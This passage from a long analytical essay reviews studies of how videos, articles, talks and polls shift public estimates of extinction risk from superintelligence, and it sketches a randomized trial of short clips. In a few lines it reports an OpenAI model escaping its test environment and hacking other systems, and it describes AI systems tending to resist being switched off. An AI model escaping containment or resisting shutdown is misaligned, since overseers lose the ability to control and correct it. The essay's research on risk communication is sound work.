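| Fox News article, on a warning from an AI "godfather" | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |

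Video's advantage is much less clear in this experiment. Yudkowsky's written article calling for AI development to be shut down raised estimates the most. The two Fox News items come closest to a fair comparison because they share an outlet, though they cover different stories. They did about equally well on the ranking measure, the video did better on the estimate, and the article did slightly better on concern.

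The increases in the averages may also come from only a few people. The median estimate rose less for the CNN video, both Fox News items and the Barten and Yampolskiy article than for the other items, and the Observatory suspects that some very high answers pulled up the averages for CNN and Fox News. In a group of 50, five people who went from 10% to 90% would raise the average by 8 points, which is the whole rise after the Fox News video, even if nobody else changed their estimate.

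The Observatory attributes the differences to trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The more trusted outlets generally did better on the ranking measure. That explanation may be right, but the Fox News video was about the White House's response to AI, a less frightening subject than a machine that escapes control. To test the explanation, researchers would have to show the same report under different logos.

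Across both studies, longer videos tended to raise awareness slightly more than shorter ones, and the same trend was clearer for articles. If length caused the difference, a one-minute clip should raise awareness less than any of these videos did. But the trend for videos is based on only a handful of them, and the Existential Risk Observatory says more data is needed.

### Was it Stephen Hawking?

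The CNN report on Hawking was probably the item that reached 64%, since the Observatory later called it an outlier that did much better than the CNN video with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on Otto's summary, suggested that it worked because people regard Hawking as a genius and don't associate him with either political side, unlike Musk. Hawking had also stated the warning plainly, saying that AI could spell the end of the human race, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking*.

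Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, watched the video and disagreed. From 1:20 until the end, it is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author, so at least three quarters of it isn't Hawking. Kraus thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the result, and pointed out that the CNBC article was mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects.

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment gives Kraus some support, because the passage that had no detectable effect ended with the same Hawking line that CNBC put in its headline. But the experiment measured views on military spending, so the passage might still have made people more afraid.

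The video with Russell fits Miller's idea better. It came from the same broadcaster, featured a respected but much less famous scientist, and scored 48%. But with two groups of 50, the margin of error on the 16-point difference is 19 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Hawking's name therefore doesn't seem to be enough to persuade people in print, though it might have made viewers take Barrat more seriously. Barrat's delivery is a plausible explanation too, but nobody has tested it. A fair test would have different people read the same script.

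### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of short-form videos about superintelligence, but researchers have run controlled tests with text. For example, a University of Zurich team showed people headlines about AI risks in experiments with more than 10,000 participants.

The nearest recent equivalent for spoken messages is a series of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals rated scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked others, and both groups then found the risk of catastrophe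 much more plausible. Engagious doesn't report a control group, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds.

Campaigners are spending money without such evidence. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, launched a video campaign against superintelligence that it planned to show in cinemas. rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous, so it only convinces viewers that extinction is bad, which they already believed. One commenter replied that many people respond better when the emotional appeal comes first and the arguments later. Another thought any advertising was better than none. There was no test for any of them to cite.

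A trial could settle much of this argument, and researchers have already run one like it with campaign clips, as Petrova (2026), in *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris*, reports. For superintelligence, it could assign people by chance to one of four groups:

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Argument | A one-minute clip that explains why superintelligence could be dangerous |
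| Emotion | A one-minute clip that warns of extinction without explaining it |
| Text | The script of the argument clip, as something to read |
| Control | A one-minute clip on an unrelated subject, such as why leaves change colour |

Comparing the argument clip with its own script would separate the effect of the format from that of the content, which Georgiadis's study couldn't do. The format may matter little, since *Let's Get Reel* (Rosendorf, 2026) found that an AI-generated video about foreign policy was no more effective than plain long text. Each video group should see one of several clips with different speakers, so that one outlier, like the CNN report, can't determine the result.

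The clips should appear in an imitation feed, among videos about cooking and football, and participants should be free to scroll past. This would make the study's purpose harder to guess and let the researchers measure how many people watch to the end. The analysis should include everyone, even those who scrolled on after a second, because a campaign pays to reach them too. If a clip raises unprompted awareness by 15 points among the third of participants who watch it and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 5 points.

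The questions should come only after the feed, so that they can't suggest AI in advance. The first would ask viewers to list three causes of extinction, because every other question reveals the subject. Viewers would then report their concern, give a probability on a single fixed scale, and rank political issues. An open question about how AI could threaten humanity would show whether they had understood the argument or were thinking of terrorists using a chatbot. A month later, the same people would answer again in a survey that doesn't mention the clips.

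To detect a 5-point rise in unprompted awareness, from 34% to 39%, the number of people needed in each group is

7.84 × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.05² ≈ 1,450

where 7.84 is the standard value for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Four groups need 5,800 people, or about 7,700 if a quarter of them don't return after a month. With 50 people per group, as in 2023, a trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 27 points.

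This wouldn't be especially expensive on an opt-in platform. At the rate Elsey and Moss paid their British respondents, ten minutes from 7,700 people would cost about £11,600 before fees. A proposal on the funding site Manifund is for a similar sum, $14,800, to measure what AI safety videos do to viewers. The money would pay for eight ten-person watch parties in Berkeley and for raters and experts to judge the videos. The proposal doesn't describe a control group.

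## What written arguments and a live talk changed

The videos and articles that Georgiadis tested in 2023 raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 6.8 points. Results from studies of other formats range from no clear change to a rise of 20 points. Those studies used written texts or live events rather than videos, so they are only indirect evidence about short clips. But they help explain why studies of much the same warning have produced different results.

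### A rise of 1 point and a rise of 20 points

The smallest rise comes from *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated it again.

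AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments as lists of premises. One argument is a condensed version of the usual one about capable AI systems with the wrong goals. It is about 80 words long and takes about half a minute to read aloud, so it is closer in length to a short-form video than the CNN report on Hawking was.

In the main poll, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. Of the 500 respondents, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. If the texts had no effect and people changed their answers at random, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so it isn't certain that the texts had any effect.

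The 20-point rise comes from a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and wrote the study themselves. They report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, with an average estimate of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 24% in the AI Impacts polls.

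The average rose much less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%. This 6.4-point rise is close to the result of the 2023 experiment. The median can move in large jumps because attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. They could match the answers of 89 people, so the median is the 45th answer in order. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the event and one more person did afterwards, the median would rise from 50% to 70%.

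Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The average rose by 6.4 points, so those who changed their answers must have moved a long way, about 25 points each if the rises and falls were equally large.

Even 6.4 points may be too high. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points (6.4 × 89 / 129).

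Starting estimates explain part of the remaining gap between Harvard and AI Impacts, because people who begin near 50% have more room to move than people who begin near zero. Odds make the two easier to compare. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An argument that doubles the odds for two people is equally strong for both, but it moves someone who starts at 50% up 17 points, to 67%, and moves Carol, the invented bus driver, up only 3 points, from 3% to 6%.

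The rise in the Harvard average multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would take the median AI Impacts respondent from 11% to 14%. The fairer comparison is therefore between a rise of about 3 points for the Harvard event and about 1 point for the AI Impacts texts. The Harvard event still seems to have had the larger effect.

### Sliders and buttons

AI Impacts had some respondents type their estimate in a box, some drag a slider, and some click a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who clicked a button gave substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggests that the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger difference in the same direction when it asked people for "1-in-X" chances instead of percentages.

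Respondents with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. If Carol drags the slider to 3% and later to 5%, the poll records a change of mind even if her opinion stayed the same. Like careless answers in the 2023 experiment, these slips distort the number of people who seem to have changed their minds more than they distort the average answer.

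Ranges can hide real changes, since someone who goes from 6% to 20% would click the same button both times. Ranges can also exaggerate small changes. A Harvard attendee's move from 59% to 61% would have counted as a 20-point rise.

### Adding the objections

In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that people who read both sides became less worried, but 40 people are too few to show by how much. In later polls without counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the difference between polls may have other causes.

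A reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, in case just seeing an objection was putting people off. AI Impacts hasn't reported such a test, but the Harvard event had something similar. Estimates still went up there after Kestin raised objections from colleagues and AI safety researchers, which Soares could answer on the spot.

Support for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat fell slightly at a debate where opponents had equal time. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion at the public debate in Canada in June 2023, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* gives the official result as a 3-point swing against the motion. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that support fell from 67% to 64%, although 92% of the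 audience had said beforehand that the debate could change their minds.

A fall of 3 points could easily be noise. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspects that they did lose some support. It is easy to follow the point that people have always been afraid of new technology, while the argument about AI systems' goals takes some explaining. That would be an even bigger problem in a one-minute clip than in a long debate.

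These three cases fit the idea that a warning can still persuade people who hear objections to it if someone answers those objections. But the cases differ in too many other ways to establish this. If the idea is right, the comments under a TikTok video could matter as much as the video, because viewers may find unanswered objections there.

### Newcomers and experts

The Harvard attendees who said they had known little about the subject moved the most:

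| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the experts (20%) went down, compared with 7% of the whole matched audience. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but they say the evidence for a downward trend among experts is weak.

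The pattern among everyone else is clearer, but attendees reported their familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a surprising argument might have rated their prior knowledge lower than people who had heard nothing new. That alone would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also found little change in experts' opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. They then read a short text and rated the statements again.

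Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Even the participants who read Aschenbrenner's account responded much like those who read the WIRED article.

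Unlike the Harvard study, this one had a comparison group. But only 87 participants continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-point scale also hides small changes, since someone whose estimate goes from 5% to 10% may still "agree" that the risks are overstated.

Field's explanation is that experts have settled on seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, and that reading a few pages doesn't change their minds. Some participants already had objections. One complained that the text naively extended a trend line into the future.

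Longer discussion doesn't necessarily change people's views more. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic about AI at the start, and neither group materially changed the other's views. The hour-long talk at Harvard changed people's views more than those four months did, so length of exposure can't be the main reason the results differ.

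The Harvard result is encouraging for campaigners because short videos can reach newcomers most easily, but the newcomers at Harvard had come to hear an hour of discussion about extinction. Most of the AI Impacts respondents were probably newcomers too, and a short text barely moved them. Newcomers seem easier to persuade only if they are also willing to listen.

### Asking people whether they changed

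Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much stronger result. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The article compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell which applicants are honest, which only want to please and which are planning to take over.

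Wilson tested four texts on 100 people. Twenty-five of them read this one, so the 52% is 13 people, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Five of the 25 were Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted the project to succeed.

The bigger problem is that Wilson never measured participants' concern before they read. Afterwards, they chose one of five answers: "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned". Someone who clicked at random would have had a 60% chance of reporting more concern and a 40% chance of being counted in a figure like the 52%.

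Careful participants can also give misleading answers to such a question. Carol was already "somewhat" concerned about AI. If the article didn't change how she felt, the accurate answer would be "no change". But that might look as if she didn't care, so she might choose "slightly more concerned" instead.

In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) call this response substitution, where people report their opinion instead of how it changed. In one of their tests, participants read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation affected their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to vote for Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it had no effect.

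Graham and Coppock also ran a randomized experiment in which only some participants read about the accusation, and everyone rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered support by 2 points among Republicans but had almost no effect among Democrats, because they hadn't intended to vote for a Republican anyway. People's answers about change had wrongly suggested that the accusation affected Democrats more.

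The paper's *Errata* confirm that answers to questions about change indicated the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 comparisons with experimental results. Letting people state their current opinion first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points, presumably because they no longer needed the question about change to express that opinion.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their opinion now, and then what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. This two-step method got the direction wrong in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test on a new COVID variant, in which 39% said they were more concerned when the question asked about change, but only 17% were more concerned by the two-step method.

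Across Wilson's four texts, 79% of readers reported more concern. If the two-step method reduced that figure in the same proportion as in the COVID test, it would fall to about 34%. Nobody has run that test with AI, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Only 19% of Wilson's participants reported no change, while 65% of AI Impacts' respondents gave the same estimate twice. Wilson's texts were longer and may have been more persuasive, but the form of the question probably explains much of the difference.

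Videos have the same problem. If a campaign asks viewers whether a clip made them more worried, many will probably say yes even if it had no effect on them.

### Concern and understanding

None of these studies tested whether people understood the argument for superintelligence risk. AI Impacts asked respondents "Do you understand this argument?", but its post doesn't report the answers, and people may say yes just to be polite.

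Before the reading, Field had experts rate how well they knew some technical terms. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to AI systems' expected tendency to seek resources and resist being switched off. Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). As in the polls that linked knowledge to worry, they may have been worried before they learned about the subject.

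Kestin and Soares found that attendees' confidence in their estimates rose by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little. They take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could also be overconfidence, since an hour with one advocate may leave a newcomer surer than the evidence allows.

AI Impacts presented one of its eleven texts as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, which suggests that many weren't following the reasoning. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested instead that it may have been a good argument about music, and that the question didn't ask what it was supposed to prove. The music text was also among the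 three worst at raising estimates of the risk, so people may have noticed that it had nothing to do with extinction.

The text about expert opinion was the least effective. Campaigners rely heavily on expert opinion, but the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Since the average respondent had initially estimated 24%, it was reasonable to lower the estimate. The poor result may therefore mean that people understood the text. A clip that quotes a low expert estimate could likewise reassure viewers who had guessed a higher one.

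Estimates rose most after people read texts about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools. Texts about AI systems with bad goals of their own had less effect. This fits the polls in which more Americans feared human misuse of AI than AI acting alone. But only about 45 people read each text, so the order of the texts could easily change if AI Impacts repeated the poll.

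## Controlled tests of short video on other subjects

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of short clips about superintelligence, but researchers have tested short videos about elections, COVID-19 and carbon offsets. A minute is a normal length for such a test. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviews a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal PNAS, in which the median exposure to the message was 101 seconds. In one experiment it describes, videos averaging 52 seconds changed people's views on immigration and welfare.

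Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve and 50% of the public agrees with a statement, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations toward agreement would raise that share to 54%, and a shift of 0.25 would raise it to 60%.

### The same message as video and as text

In the 2023 experiment on AI, the videos and articles differed in content as well as format. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* by comparing each video with its own transcript. They tested 48 political ads on 4,266 Americans and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 on another 3,343. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the short video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or get no message. Everyone then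 rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, transcript compared with no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Agreement, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Belief that the event shown really happened, video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Willingness to share, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
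| Interest in learning more, video compared with transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The videos' full effect on agreement is the sum of the first two rows, about 0.15 for the ads and 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips. On a question that split people evenly, the ads would have raised agreement by about 6 points as videos and 3 points as transcripts.

The advantage of video is minimal in absolute terms, as the paper's title says, but the videos still had about twice the effect of the transcripts. The ratio was similar in the 2023 experiment on AI, where videos raised estimates of the risk by about 10 points and articles by about 5, so video's apparent advantage there could be real. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that transcripts are dull to read, and that a well-written article might narrow the gap.

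Video had a much larger advantage in convincing people that an event had happened. For example, after an ad in which Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college, participants rated how sure they were that he had said it, which they could be sure of even if they disagreed with him.

Participants had to prove that they could watch and listen to a test clip before taking part, so the experiments can't show which format is better at stopping someone who is scrolling. Wittenberg and colleagues think it's possible that video is better, in which case its advantage in a feed would be larger than in their results.

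A more recent test found no advantage for video over long text. Rosendorf compared four versions of a foreign policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text and a short text. The study's plan was registered before data collection began. The video didn't produce the strongest emotional response, although that is supposed to be video's main strength, and it did slightly worse than the text with images. The video and both long texts beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

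Detail seems to have mattered more than format in that experiment, which would put one-minute clips at a disadvantage because they have room for only about 150 spoken words. But an AI-generated video may be less persuasive than a real person talking to the camera, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for the clips that campaigners pay creators to make.

### Clips with little or no argument

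Some clips change opinions without giving any reasons. *TikTok “edits” can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Kevin Munger and Valerie Li with 2,303 American adults. It tested "edits", short TikTok videos that set footage of a famous person to dramatic music. One group watched three edits of politicians, and a control group watched three of celebrities such as Cristiano Ronaldo. An edit that made Donald Trump look powerful raised his rating by 3.1 points on a 100-point scale, and one that made him look attractive raised it by 2.2 points. Neither of the two Joe Biden edits had a significant effect on his rating.

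Munger and Li suspect that the Trump edits were better made. If so, we can learn little about short video in general from testing one or two clips. The result also suggests that a skilfully edited clip of a frightening robot could make people more wary of AI without teaching them anything about it.

*They approve but they don't act* reports an experiment that compared six versions of a video about carbon offsets (payments that cancel out a person's emissions) with no video. Five versions told viewers that other people approve of offsetting, that others do it, or both. Viewers of these versions reported a stronger intention to offset than the control group, averaging 3.13 to 3.62 compared with 2.83. The sixth version didn't mention other people, and its viewers averaged 3.19, which was not significantly higher than the control group's average.

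The paper concludes that the video would not have worked without the appeal to other people. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the sixth version, which had no significant effect, had a higher average than one of the versions that did. The version with the lower average could still pass the significance test because the analysis adjusted for what people had intended beforehand. A direct comparison between the versions would be more convincing. The idea would be easy to test with AI, since a clip could mention that most Americans want development to slow down.

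### Four months of following creators

All of these experiments showed people a few messages and questioned them soon afterwards. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to how people normally use TikTok. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged many of them to follow five new creators in their own feeds.

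Participants were randomly assigned to different kinds of creator. One kind posted mostly about politics from a progressive point of view, in videos with a median length of 88 seconds. Another posted mostly about food, fashion and similar subjects but sometimes covered a policy issue, in videos with a median of 53 seconds. A placebo group followed creators who avoided politics. Another group got text messages and emails that summarised similar policy content, and a pure control group got nothing.

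Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz about their creators' videos. They watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator over the whole period. The quizzes covered only non-political details, so people didn't learn the answers to the survey from them.

Just before the election, participants who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than those of the placebo group. On an evenly divided question, that would be a difference of 4 to 6 percentage points.

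The followers of progressive creators differed much less from the pure control group, ending up only a few hundredths of a standard deviation to its left. This is because the placebo group had moved almost 0.1 standard deviations to the right of the control group. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the placebo group moved because its members spent more time on social media and saw more conservative content there than they would normally agree with. If that is correct, the placebo group is the better comparison for a campaigner, whose clips compete with other clips for the same viewing time. But the placebo group's move was only weakly significant, and if it was noise, the larger figures overstate the creators' influence.

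A donation test in January gives firmer evidence. When participants chose between causes, those who had followed progressive creators were about 10 percentage points more likely to favour liberal causes than those in either the placebo or the control group. They were no more likely to vote or protest.

Creators who rarely mentioned politics changed participants' policy views about as much as political creators did. If participants watched a typical selection of videos, they saw about 11 to 15 political clips from the mostly non-political creators and 42 to 58 from the political ones. About a dozen clips, or roughly ten minutes of viewing, may therefore have been enough to change views. Participants rated the mostly non-political creators as more trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt connected to the creators they followed. An AI safety group might therefore have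 more influence through a cooking channel that mentions superintelligence once a month than through a channel devoted to the subject.

The biggest limitation is that the study paid people to watch. Participants who got only recommendations, or a dollar for each creator they followed, reported watching about 30% as much extra content as those who took quizzes, and remembered far less of it. But people who choose a creator themselves probably trust that creator more than people who are paid to watch, so Chmel and colleagues think their results may understate the influence of creators on their real followers.

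Some of the study's authors manage the Better Internet Initiative, which paid creators to make policy videos that the study tested. But the academic authors registered their plan in advance, and only they had access to the data.

In a smaller field experiment, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026) randomly assigned students at the University of Missouri to watch popular Democratic-leaning TikToks, Republican-leaning ones, or non-political ones, mostly of animals. According to Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026), a week of political clips did not change the students' positions but made them sadder, angrier and more anxious. Part of the difference in mood may be because the animal videos cheered up the comparison group.

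The results of the two field experiments don't necessarily conflict. The students watched for a week (Chmel and colleagues describe that study as lasting a month), while the other participants had more than two months to get to know the creators they watched before the first follow-up survey. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is also easy to miss without thousands of participants.

Because short videos can affect mood, viewers' answers to a question such as "How concerned are you about AI?" after a clip about AI could reflect a bad mood as well as a changed belief.

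### Learning and the sense of having learned

Following creators affected people's knowledge more than their opinions. Chmel and colleagues asked three multiple-choice questions about current political news, such as which state Tim Walz governed. The control group got 43% right before the election and 57% right in January, when the questions were different. The table shows how much better the other groups did.

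| Group | Before the election | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly political creators | +19 points | +14 points |
| Mostly non-political creators | +10 points | +8 points |
| Placebo creators | +5 points | +6 points |
| Texts and emails | +4 points | +3 points |

The 19-point gain means the average participant got 1.9 of the three questions right instead of 1.3. Some of the gain probably came from extra time on social media, because even participants who followed creators who avoided politics did slightly better than the control group.

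The January figures may be less reliable. One question asked whom the special counsel Jack Smith had dropped charges against in November 2024, and the paper gives the correct answer as Hunter Biden, when it was Donald Trump. If the researchers scored responses using that answer, and didn't just misreport it in the paper, they marked some right answers wrong.

People who learn from an easy, entertaining video may come to think they understand more than they do. The creator experiment shows no clear sign of this. Those who followed the mostly non-political creators learned more about politics but didn't report following it more closely, so they may not have noticed they were learning. But the experiment didn't measure how sure they felt of an argument, which is different from how closely they followed politics.

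Short videos may still make viewers overconfident. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to judge information as true when it is easy to process. A clip that is easy to follow could therefore make the case for superintelligence risk feel stronger without making it clearer, as the Harvard talk may have done for newcomers.

The answers to the knowledge questions in the creator experiment were also much easier to learn from a clip than the argument about superintelligence. The question about Walz can be answered with one word, "Minnesota", but to explain why a capable AI system might resist being switched off, a viewer has to remember several steps and how they connect. The experiment shows that people can pick up facts from clips of about a minute, but it doesn't show whether they can pick up a chain of reasoning.

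### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments can't show whether people's new opinions last. Wittenberg and colleagues, for example, asked their questions right after each message. In the earlier research they summarise, newspaper opinion pieces had lasting effects on people's policy views, while video ads had small and brief effects on their views of candidates. The difference may come more from the subject than the format, because people tend to hold firmer opinions about candidates than about policies.

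PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fake videos made viewers think worse of the politicians shown. The negative feelings had largely disappeared within a week.

In the creator experiment, the differences in policy views were larger just before the election than in January. It's hard to tell how much of this drop was the effect fading, because the quizzes continued until late December and the election came in between. The donation results show that some influence remained in January, but participants had been earning money for watching until shortly before then.

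Suppose 1,000 people watch a clip about superintelligence, and it raises the share who call the risk serious from 50% to 54%, a net gain of 40 people. If half the effect fades, the net gain falls to 20 people, or 2 points.

It also matters what happens to the other half. The effect could drop by half in the first week and then stay there, or it could keep halving every week:

| Time since the clip | Half fades once | Half fades every week |
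|---|---|---|
| Same day | 4 points | 4 points |
| One week | 2 points | 2 points |
| Two weeks | 2 points | 1 point |
| Four weeks | 2 points | 0.25 points |

Researchers can't tell a lasting effect from one that is about to vanish with a single survey after one week, so they need at least one later survey. They also need many more participants. By the formula used earlier for a trial of AI clips, detecting a 4-point shift from 50% takes about 2,400 people per group, and a 2-point shift takes about 9,800.

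Repetition can make up for some of the fading. If people see a new clip every week, each clip adds 4 points, and half of the accumulated effect fades between clips, the shift just after each clip will be 4 points, then 6, then 7, and will eventually level off just below 8. If the clips stop, the shift will disappear within weeks. This calculation optimistically assumes that the tenth clip works as well as the first.

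### What carries over to superintelligence

The best reason to expect clips about superintelligence to have larger effects is that most people have thought about it much less than about abortion or Donald Trump, so their opinions are less settled. The COVID-19 transcripts, which covered a fairly new subject, changed agreement twice as much as the transcripts of the political ads. But the two experiments used different people and different kinds of clips, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be similar.

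People aren't always easy to persuade about unfamiliar subjects, either. In the AI Impacts polls, short texts about AI risk raised the average estimate by only about 1 point. People may have few fixed opinions about superintelligence, but they also have little knowledge to connect a new claim to. An ad about the minimum wage can remind viewers of things they already know, whereas a clip about superintelligence has to use part of its minute to define the word.

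Campaigners may gain less than they hope from weaker party loyalties on AI, because party loyalty was a smaller obstacle in these experiments than one might expect. The Trump edits had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, video's advantage over text didn't depend on viewers' party, and Chmel and colleagues found signs that progressive creators had more influence on people who initially disagreed with them. If the same holds for AI, conservatives may be a more promising audience than their lower concern suggests. Opinion on AI has also become more partisan since 2023, so any advantage from weak loyalties may be shrinking.

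Video's greatest strength is convincing people that something really happened, which only partly helps with the risk from superintelligent AI. No superintelligent system has taken control, so there is no such event to film. Creators can show a scientist giving a warning, or a real incident such as the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment, which worked well as a script in Engagious's focus groups. But footage can't show how one escaped model could lead to the end of humanity, so viewers would still have to make that connection themselves.

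The results on trust probably carry over better to AI, since they depend more on the relationship between creators and their followers than on the subject. A creator whose followers trust them on health insurance has a good chance of being believed about AI. That trust wouldn't help an organisation posting clips from its own new account, where nobody knows the speaker.

These results don't mean that voters would start to treat AI as a priority. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment with political ads, people who had just watched a video rated its subject as more important than people who saw no message did, by 0.15 standard deviations. Chmel and colleagues found no systematic change in which issues people put first, even after months of following creators whose videos had changed their views on policy.

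## Extinction or everyday harms: tests of which message moves people

A one-minute clip leaves little time for explanation, so campaigners have to choose which danger to focus on. Among people who agree that superintelligence could end humanity, some would open with that danger, while others would start with subjects the public already worries about, such as jobs and children. Researchers have tested both kinds of message as written statements, headlines, articles and scripts, but none of the tests described here used short-form videos.

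### Why extinction might fail to mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue against leading with extinction. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They take existential risk seriously but think three years of prominent warnings have failed to create a mass movement, and they offer three psychological reasons for this.

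One possible reason that warnings of extinction may not move people is that they avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people anxious, and they respond by dismissing the message and holding on more tightly to what they already believe. Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up in a way most people find unrealistic. The last is the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Parents can do this more easily with the loss of a child than with an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

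Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI, and some evidence doesn't fit them. In their own message test, statements about weapons of mass destruction did better than statements about existential risk, although both remind people of death. About half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, so many people seem able to imagine rapid progress.

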